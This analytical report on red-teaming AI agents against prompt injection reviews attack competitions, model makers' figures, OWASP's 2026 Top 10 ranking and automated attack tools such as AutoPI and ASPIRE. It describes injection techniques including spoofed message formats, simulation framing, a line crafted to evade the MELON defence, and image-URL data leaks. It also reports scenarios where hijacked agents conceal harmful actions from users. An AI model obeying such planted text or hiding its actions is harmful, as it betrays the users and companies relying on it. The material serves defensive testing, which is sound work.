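*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the largest comparison of attacks typed by the user with attacks hidden in data. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, a shopping agent must not sell a gun to a 14-year-old. Participants saw the agents' replies immediately and could revise their attacks. Automated judges ruled on the results, and human experts heard appeals.

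| What the attack achieved | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adoption of a goal that conflicts with the rules | 7.0% | No data |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Per session, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a forbidden action. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

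Participants in this uncontrolled comparison chose their own targets and routes, and the mix of scenarios differed between the table's two columns, so the indirect attacks may have had easier goals. But indirect attacks did better in every category that allowed both routes, which suggests that the route mattered. The models date from early 2025, so later results are a better guide to how often attacks on current models will work. The table is more useful for its ranking of harms. Testing hidden instructions is more informative for an agent with powerful tools than for a chatbot that only produces text.

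### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that used only hidden instructions. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and, under a new condition, give the user a final answer with no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an email assistant whether anything is urgent. A fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

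The competition had 41 scenarios, and 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, a program checked the tool calls for the harmful action, and a model scored how well the answer hid it. An attempt had to pass both checks to count as a success, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.82%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

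The requirement to hide the action lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. A company would care about every harmful action, since an agent that admits what it did can still lose the company a contract. A team should therefore record the action and the concealment separately.

Other features of the design raise the rates. Participants saw the whole conversation their text would go into and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, while a real applicant knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted text, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. The limit applies only to one-step attacks, because participants could not follow up on the agent's response.

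They also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore has good reason to develop attacks on the most resistant one. Attackers can also reuse the same wording for different purposes. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

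### What the model makers report

A single overall score can hide a model's weakness to a particular technique. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), includes tests of a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When an adaptive attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario and could use any technique, the model held out in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to "turn injection", in which the planted text imitates the format of a new message in the conversation, the model held out in only 36%.

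The free attacker broke 40% of scenarios and the restricted attacker broke 64%, even though the free attacker could have used all the same attacks. Its search must have spent attempts on less promising techniques and missed attacks that would have worked. A good result from running a general-purpose attack tool against documents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a team might think. The team should reserve some attempts for fake message formats alone, particularly if the application pastes documents into the conversation without removing such formatting.

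OpenAI's figures show the same gap between direct and indirect attacks as the 2025 competition. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one in 10,000 attacks therefore succeeded when the text came from the user, and about one in 35 when it came from elsewhere. Both rates depend on the attacks OpenAI chose, so a team can learn more from the difference between them than from either rate alone.

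Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 warns that fixed sets of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is. It also reports, as Damianakis and Psounis recount, that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the chat. Recruiters often paste emails into assistants, so a test plan for hidden instructions should include pasted text as well as uploaded files.

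All three companies also use the benchmark from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of its attacks. A high score on these replays shows that a model resists attacks its makers have already seen, so results against an adaptive attacker deserve more weight.

### If the model resists most injections

A company that uses one of the best current models could argue, with good evidence, that its developer has largely dealt with the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 was fooled in 0.5% of attempts when hundreds of people with inside knowledge were competing to fool it. When Damianakis and Psounis set four adaptive attackers on the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, none succeeded in more than 6.2% of 97 scenarios. A red team with 3,000 attempts is unlikely to do better. It would need 598 attempts, a fifth of its budget, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least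 one success at a rate of 0.5%, and the result would confirm what the developer has already published.

But the success rate per attempt measures how long an attacker has to search, not the risk to each victim. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average to find a text that works, and can make those attempts privately on their own account. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who sends a tested email to a thousand people can therefore expect far more than five successes. The exact number is hard to estimate because the replays used the same conversation each time, and real inboxes differ.

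Scores from single attempts are particularly suspect. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the target's replies and changes its approach each round. The attacks succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, so a team that tried everything once would have reported almost perfect security. Defences added around a model have a worse record. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

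Long tasks may be a weak point even for the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in finding such flaws, says its benchmark is the only known one in which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. This suggests that a team should hide its test instructions in the longest and messiest tasks its users perform, not only in a one-page CV.

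Many applications don't use the most resistant models. In the replays, attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, compared with 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues have released 95 attacks on Qwen, which are a good starting point for a company that runs an open model on its own servers. None of them worked on any closed model in the study, so a company with a closed model would learn little from them.

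If a team's model resists hidden instructions well, the most productive tests are of the parts of the application that the model's developer never saw. The team can test whether data can leave the application without having to fool the model. A tester logs in as a recruiter and openly asks the assistant to display an image from the team's own server, with a made-up salary in the image's address. If the salary appears in the server's records, the application can leak data through the same kind of route as Copilot, and only the model's resistance protects the data. The test takes one or two attempts, and the fix doesn't depend on any model.

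The team can then spend a few hundred attempts on its own document converter, memory and plug-ins, which may strip the labels that show the model where text came from. The harmful action should be close to the assistant's normal work, as in the contract scenario, because an order to reject a rival applicant stands out less than an order to email a stranger. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method in which attacks adapt and the tester isolates one variable. With the recruiting assistant, the tester could move the same order from a CV to a calendar invitation before changing its wording. The tester also needs a run with a clean CV, since the assistant might have rejected the rival without the hidden order.

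### If the design limits what hidden text can do

Some developers now build the application so that text from outside cannot determine its actions, rather than trying to make the model recognise an injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted documents, but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or a summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

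Suppose a recruiter asks for a summary of a CV and wants it emailed to the hiring manager. The program's steps are fixed before any model reads the CV: fetch the file, summarise it, look up the manager's address, and send the email. An instruction in the CV to send the salary file to a stranger can't add a step, however cleverly it is worded. Damianakis and Psounis therefore think that rewriting an injection cannot test such a design, which would make even 1,000 attempts at new phrasings useless.

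They are right about attacks that need a new action, but the summary is different because a model still has to read the CV to write it. Damianakis and Psounis write in their taxonomy that even the strongest designs don't stop the model from confusing instructions with data. A hidden line could make the model call the applicant an outstanding fit, and the program would then send this verdict to the hiring manager as planned. For this kind of attack, the wording matters as much as it does without CaMeL, so the team should keep testing attacks on the content of answers.

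The policies need separate tests, which take few attempts. If a recruiter asks the assistant to reply to an applicant at the address given in the CV, the application has to accept a destination that comes from untrusted text. The team should check whether the same policy would let the assistant attach internal interview notes. It should also try requests whose steps can't be planned in advance, such as working through a list of tasks in a file. A strict design would refuse these requests or ask the user, but a developer under pressure to make them work may have let them bypass the protection. Where the software asks the user to approve a doubtful step, the team should check that the message shows enough for the user to notice a wrong address.

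Passing work between agents creates another risk, because an agent may trust another agent's message even when its contents came from a web page. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a version of the design for groups of agents, by James Peters-Gill and colleagues. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, but on another the agents completed an average of 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with separate safeguards. A company that has protected each agent separately should also test the handovers by planting text where the first agent will read it and checking what the last one does.

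Many products are advertised as controlling an agent's actions but don't give CaMeL's guarantee. Damianakis and Psounis tested three published defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, by replaying injections that had worked on an unprotected agent. They tried one injection in each of 351 scenarios, once and without changes. The injections succeeded again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. An attacker who adapted to the defence would probably do better. The defences also lowered the agents' success rate at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

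Before dividing its attempts, the team should ask the developer whether anything the model reads in a document can affect which tool runs next, or with what arguments. If it can, new wordings are still worth trying against the tools. If it can't, the team can move those attempts to false summaries, policy exceptions and handovers between agents.

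## Whether recorded incidents or expert judgement should set the order

Competitions and laboratory tests measure how often an attack works when skilled people try it, but not how often anyone tries it on a real application or how much damage it does there. A team could look for that information in records of past incidents or ask people who attack and defend LLM applications for a living. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published an edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications that used both sources, which gave sharply different results for prompt injection.

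### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions of OWASP's list relied on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For the new edition, according to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the total and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list expresses a consensus, and they did not want one unusual year of data to overturn it. They wanted the incident data to move a risk only where it differed greatly from the vote.

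Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by a company that sells security testing, sets out the changes in rank.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against its instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
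| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts what the model learns from |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge computing costs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or software act on a false answer |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract the system prompt or other hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index behind document search leaks or misleads |
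| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output too much |

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. The two rankings were close for sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

An invented example shows how a risk can have few recorded incidents and still come first. Suppose five risks compete for a top three, and each gets a vote score and an incident score from 0 to 100. The combined score is

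0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score.

| Risk (all scores invented) | Vote | Incidents | Combined | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 60 | 80 | 65 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 65 | 40 | 58.75 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 90 | 37.5 | 5 |

Prompt injection would rank last if only incidents counted. It ranks first because voters scored it 30 points above the next risk, and votes count three times as much as incidents. Excessive agency is fourth in the vote, but its incidents move it above the supply chain. If the two measures had equal weight, prompt injection would score 55 and tie with misinformation for third.

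The size of the voters' margin affects the order in this example, and it probably did in the real list too. Suppose OWASP had averaged ranks instead of scores. A risk that was first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while a risk that was second on both would get 2 and rank higher. Invicti's description suggests that sensitive information disclosure was second on both, or close to it. Prompt injection could then have stayed ahead only if the method reflected how strongly practitioners preferred it.

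### Whether strong defences explain the gap

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

It is plausible that few injection incidents are recorded because teams work hard to prevent them, since the best current models resist most injections and many companies add filters. But the same argument could be made for any risk. If many incidents count as evidence that a risk is serious, and few incidents count as evidence that teams are working hard on it, no incident count could lower its rank, so the explanation needs a prediction that could turn out wrong.

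If defence explains the gap, successful injections should be common wherever defences are weak. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so these routes should make up a larger share of recorded injections than of use. Companies have worked hard for decades to prevent data leaks, yet leaks remain prominent in the incident record. Defensive effort therefore doesn't always keep a risk out of the databases, although privacy laws that require companies to report leaks may account for some of the difference.

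Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, better models can't be the main reason for the low count. The software around the models would have to be stopping the attacks, but many applications have little such software.

Under-reporting would produce the same low count. If an applicant wins an interview by hiding an instruction in their application, the recruiter sees only a slightly generous rating, which nobody would think to report. Even when someone notices, the developer may not accept that anything is wrong. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agent behaviour in AppOmni's attack was intended, and vulnerability databases are unlikely to list intended behaviour.

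The choice of database also matters. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in widely used products so that customers can install a fix. An injection that works only against one company's own recruiting assistant doesn't fit that purpose. Databases of AI harms have a wider scope, but those that draw on the news reflect what journalists choose to cover. One entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026), concerns a product launch that might lead to losses. Another, *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), is about AI that prevented harm. OWASP may have used a different database or screened out such entries, but anyone who counts records has to decide how to treat them.

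An attack can also go uncounted if someone files it under its result. EchoLeak began with an injection and ended with leaked data, so a classifier that gives each record one label could file it under either. If reports usually describe the damage but not how the attack began, a single label will tend to reflect the damage. The 1,075 records that OWASP's classifiers could not sort might include more injections, because a report with little detail is especially likely to omit how the attack began.

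Finally, the voters may overrate prompt injection. It is easy to demonstrate on a conference stage, and some of the people who warn about it sell protection against it. The voters may also have been judging something other than past harm. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the data measures what has caused harm. A practitioner could reasonably vote for prompt injection because it leads to leaks and unwanted actions, even though the record lists those outcomes under other names.

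Misinformation helps a little to separate these explanations. A false answer needs no attacker and any user can see it, whereas an injection often works best when nobody sees it. This difference in visibility would make misinformation rank higher in the incident record and prompt injection rank lower. The defence effect explains both rankings only if teams also neglect misinformation, which Invicti thinks they do. Both explanations could be true, and it would take better evidence to show how much each contributes.

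| Possible cause of the low count | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Strong defences | Logs show many blocked injections, and similar applications without the defences suffer far more successful ones |
| Under-reporting | Investigators search a random sample of companies' logs and find successful injections that no database lists |
| Choice of databases | Prompt injection ranks much higher in other sources, such as insurance claims or reports from paid bug hunters |
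| Filing by result | People reread the records and find that many leaks and unwanted actions began with an injection |
| Overrating by experts | Poorly defended applications receive many injections, and careful audits still find little damage |

OWASP already has the records, so rereading them could come first. Two people could read a random sample of 300 and label the entry point and the result separately. If 30 of the 300 began with an injection, the share among all 6,639 would probably be between 7% and 14%, or roughly 470 to 920 incidents. Comparing that with the number OWASP filed under prompt injection would show how many were filed under other categories. Until someone does this, OWASP's defence effect is one reasonable guess among several. Misfiling and under-reporting deserve at least as much attention, because both follow from how people write incident reports.

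### Injections on the web and in exploit reports

Counts of attack attempts avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a victim noticing the attack. The scan that found over 12,000 injections covered 1.2 billion web addresses, so about one address in 100,000 contained an injection. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every 100 days.

Neither agents nor attackers choose web pages at random. Someone who wants to mislead shopping agents, for example, will put instructions in product reviews. The scan also gives no estimate for emails, CVs or support tickets, which matter more to many companies than the open web. An injection found on a page may be a joke, a researcher's test or an attack that wouldn't work on any current model.

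Damianakis and Psounis also cite Google's finding of 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04), but two measurements three months apart are too few to establish a trend, and better detection can also raise a count. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that few incidents are on record because nobody attempts these attacks. They are compatible with strong defences, unreported successes and many clumsy attacks that fail.

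OWASP's round-ups of exploits give more detail about fewer cases. The website Claw Times reports that the round-up for the first quarter of 2026 covers incidents only up to 11 April and leaves a larger set of later ones to the next round-up. The round-up matches each incident to entries in two of OWASP's lists, which makes it less likely that a label describing the damage will obscure how the attacker got in. A team can model its own tests on these cases, but can't use them to judge how common an attack is, because the compilers choose cases they find instructive.

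### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, describes the company's investigation, which mentions a hijacked AI tool. The table is based on that account and two others: Markovic (2026), *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, and Constantin (2026), *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

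| Date | What happened | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software | Bait |
| September | Fake employers gave a second engineer a coding test that contained malware | None needed |
| 20 October | The attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over two more engineers' computers | Unclear |
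| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets | None needed |

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the theft was the victim's own AI tool. He calls it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's AI tools.

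The attack family is unknown. Markovic quotes Binance's report as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, and that phrase fits several different attacks. The attackers controlled an engineer's computer, so they might have posed as him and typed requests to a tool with very wide permissions. They might have claimed to be someone more senior, or planted instructions in a file that a colleague's assistant would read. They might also have used no prompt and instead replaced the tool with a malicious copy, as they did with another program on the same computer.

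Anyone who classifies the theft as prompt injection is therefore guessing. Headlines could also mislead someone classifying incidents. Landymore's headline blames employees who were "vibe coding" (having an AI write software), but the June malware was in Homebrew, not in an AI model.

A simple count also gives this theft the same weight as a chatbot's rude reply. If a database had 6,638 trivial records and this one, the theft would make up 0.015% of the incidents and nearly all of the losses. Weighting incidents by their losses would fix this, but one theft could then determine the whole ranking.

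Other companies can learn from the case without knowing the family. A tester can log in as an ordinary engineer and plainly ask the company's internal AI tool to run a harmless command on a colleague's computer. If the tool complies, an attacker who steals one laptop may be able to use the tool to reach other computers.

### What one team can learn from everyone's incidents

OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but a team can't use that ranking to decide which of the three attack families to test first. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Jailbreaks, role prompts and hidden instructions can all fit that description, so the top rank is no reason to test documents before the chat window.

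Both role prompts and hidden instructions can exploit excessive agency, so it isn't an attack family either. The votes and the incidents both indicate that it matters, and Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says in OWASP's announcement that this shows enterprises where to start. For a team with an agent, this is the most useful result in the list because it supports checking the tools' permissions first.

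The order of risks for one kind of application can be the reverse of the order for all applications combined. Another invented example has 900 chatbots that only answer questions and 100 agents that handle email.

| Recorded incidents (invented) | 900 chatbots | 100 email agents | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Overall, there are 90 misinformation incidents and 20 injections, but among the email agents there are 20 injections and only 9 misinformation incidents. A team testing an email agent would therefore start with the wrong risk if it followed the overall totals. Teams can seldom correct for this using public databases, because nobody knows how many applications of each kind exist or how many people attack them.

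Repeated incidents in the counts across all applications prove that a failure happens outside the laboratory, so a team whose application has the relevant feature should test for it. A low count is a poor reason to drop a test, because attacks can go unrecorded in many ways. For example, the team with the recruiting assistant could add a test for misinformation by giving the assistant 50 ordinary CVs and checking every statement in its summaries. A plan built only from jailbreaks, role prompts and hidden instructions would leave this test out because it involves no attack.

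The application's own design is better evidence for ordering the tests than either of OWASP's measures. The experts' ranking can help when the design leaves two tests equally urgent. A team doesn't need to copy the three-to-one weighting, which OWASP chose for a list that serves thousands of different applications.

OWASP's main advice holds whichever explanation of the gap is right. It tells developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates new behaviour each time, and that companies should work on noticing failures quickly.

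A red team can measure how quickly a company notices attacks and how far to trust its incident record. Suppose the testers carry out 20 successful but harmless injections over a month without warning the staff who monitor the application. If the staff report two, they are catching about one in ten, and a year with three recorded injections may have had about thirty. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, and real attackers may hide better than the testers. But if the staff report none of the 20, an empty incident record is no evidence that the application is safe.

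## Whether to measure how often attacks succeed or how many kinds succeed

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a CV, phrased as a note from the head of HR, and the recruiting assistant obeys it in 3 of 40 tries. The tester could spend the next 400 attempts rewording that note until it works nearly every time, or she could try ten kinds of text that nobody has used on this assistant. Rewording gives the company a reliable demonstration and a high success rate. Trying new kinds may turn up nothing, but it can also expose a weakness that would remain after the company fixes the problem with fake HR notes.

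Most people who build automated attack tools have designed them to raise the attack success rate. A newer group also reports technique coverage, the share of techniques in a catalogue that succeeded at least once against the target.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Both groups agree that replaying a list of known attacks is not enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It is the study mentioned earlier, in which most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attacks. The team, largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attacks that all follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to working, keeps the best and revises them. A program ran the loop in some tests, and people ran it in others, including more than 500 participants in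 an online competition.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from the rest | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on example injections | 2% | 96% |

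Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from a hidden instruction. An automated search for attacks beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. Given that information, the search produced attacks with an added line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instruction. The agent then didn't repeat the tool call in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

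A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks may mean only that the defence detects those particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence sound. But the harder testers try to break a defence and fail, the stronger the evidence that it is sound.

Their figures don't measure how quickly a small team would succeed, because the researchers gave the attacker a large computing budget and picked whichever attack they thought would do best against each defence. The human participants together broke every scenario in a selected set and the automated search broke 69%, but that compares hundreds of people with one program.

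An adaptive attacker can also miss kinds of attack that would work, because it can use every attempt to adapt a single idea. That probably happened in Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, where an attacker free to use any technique succeeded in fewer scenarios than one limited to fake message formats.

### Six ways to build an injection

Counting kinds of attack requires a list whose entries don't overlap. Damianakis and Psounis offer one in their catalogue, PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text, not by the attack's goal or delivery route. They start from a simplified account of the six steps a model takes before it acts on an instruction: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the situation, and chooses a form for its reply. An attacker can interfere with any of these steps without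 changing the request, so each step gives one class of attack.

| Class | What the attacker changes | In a CV that asks for a top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The order itself | A bare command, or one that cancels earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formatting that imitates a system message or a tool result |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | The order in code or in another language |
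| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim that the head of HR has approved the rating |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A claim that the assistant is running in a simulation |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | A demand that the summary open with a set verdict |

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Real attacks usually combine several techniques, and the median template from published benchmarks uses three from two classes. The count of six classes is a working estimate, and Damianakis and Psounis accept that someone could reasonably merge two of them.

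They labelled 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and found that the agent benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the six classes. Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent cover two. AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and chat that is widely used in research, covers four. None of these benchmarks contains scenario framing. Agent Security Bench tests a defence only against plain commands and fake formatting, so a good score there is almost no evidence that the defence can handle attacks that use persuasion or disguise.

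People who attack a defended system use a different mix of techniques from the one in the benchmark templates. LLMail-Inject was a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant with several defences switched on. In a sample of 4,000 entries, 69% used obfuscation, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates; 76% used structural spoofing, compared with 35%; and 67% used social engineering, compared with 29%. Most entries failed, so these percentages show what attackers try against a defended system, which may not be what works.

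Damianakis and Psounis, however, examined thirteen disclosed incidents and found instruction manipulation in all of them and obfuscation in one. In many, the delivery was decisive, as with the image that carried data out of Copilot. A team that tries all six classes through the CV upload has therefore covered attack construction well but has hardly tested delivery.

### Refining one attack or sweeping the catalogue

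Damianakis and Psounis then built an automated attacker, AutoPI, that can use its attempts either way. One model writes the injections, the target reads them during a task, and if an injection fails, a judge model explains why. Each scenario starts with the same ready-made attack, called the seed. On AgentDojo, the seed presents the attacker's instruction as an important message from the user.

AutoPI refines by rewriting the seed repeatedly. It sweeps by writing one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques (the published 131 and one extra entry), then reworking each failure up to three times. Including the seed, a sweep takes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts. The table compares the two strategies at 529 attempts per scenario on about 950 AgentDojo scenarios, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

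| | Refining the seed | Sweeping the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Techniques that worked at least once | 20 of 34 | 31 of 34 |
| Techniques found by attempt 100 | 20 | 24 |

After attempt 100, refining kept breaking scenarios but found no new technique. Almost all of its successes (99%) used a technique from the seed. Running both strategies in full broke 70.6% of the scenarios, only slightly more than refining alone. So the sweep adds little for a team that wants to know which tasks an attacker could hijack, but it adds a great deal for a team that wants to know what to repair, because the two strategies together found 32 working techniques.

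Refining also needs a good starting point. On a second benchmark, the same seed broke none of the 41 scenarios. Refining it broke 12 and the sweep broke 14, with 529 attempts each. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant model in the study, refining and sweeping each broke 6 of 97 scenarios, but the sweep used nine techniques and refining used five. With only six successes each, the technique counts could easily change. Still, these results show no advantage to refining against a resistant model, which is what many companies now use.

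Some of the sweep's lead in coverage may come from the measure itself, since AutoPI builds attacks from the same catalogue used to score them. Damianakis and Psounis had the successes labelled by a procedure that used only the text, and they compared tools at equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average and the best rival tool covered 20.4, a much smaller lead than the 31 to 22 in the full results. On a measure of variety that ignores the catalogue, the same rival did as well or better when they counted all scenarios. AutoPI also stops at its first success in each scenario, so any technique that would have worked later is not recorded.

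*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a different design. Its tool first maps which sources an agent reads and which tools it can call. An "explore" model then proposes attacks on untested routes, while an "exploit" model repeats and extends attacks that have worked or nearly worked. The paper counts each distinct combination of harmful consequence, injection method and location of the injected text as one vulnerability.

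| Models in use | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploring alone lowered the success rate by 5.5 percentage points but found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. Using both models gave the highest success rate and found the most vulnerabilities. If each model ran as many tests in the pair as it did alone, the pair ran about twice as many in total. That would explain part of the rise from 81 to 96 vulnerabilities, but not the higher success rate.

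The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. ASPIRE attacked the same agent behind three defences. The right-hand column gives the reduction in distinct vulnerabilities that Damianakis and Psounis report.

| Defence | Share of tests that succeeded | Fall in distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

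PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate the most, while MELON barely reduced it. However, MELON reduced the number of distinct vulnerabilities the most. None of the three defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

### Whether more successes lead to a better defence

Model developers train on the attacks their red teams find, but finding more working attacks does not always lead to a stronger model. In one experiment, training on attacks from the tool that found more of them mostly produced a weaker model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

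The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three attacks that neither had encountered in training. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. They repeated the comparison with a second model and with another training method, in which the model imitates recorded good behaviour instead of earning rewards. Each cell below gives the number of hijacked tasks out of 40.

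| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 |

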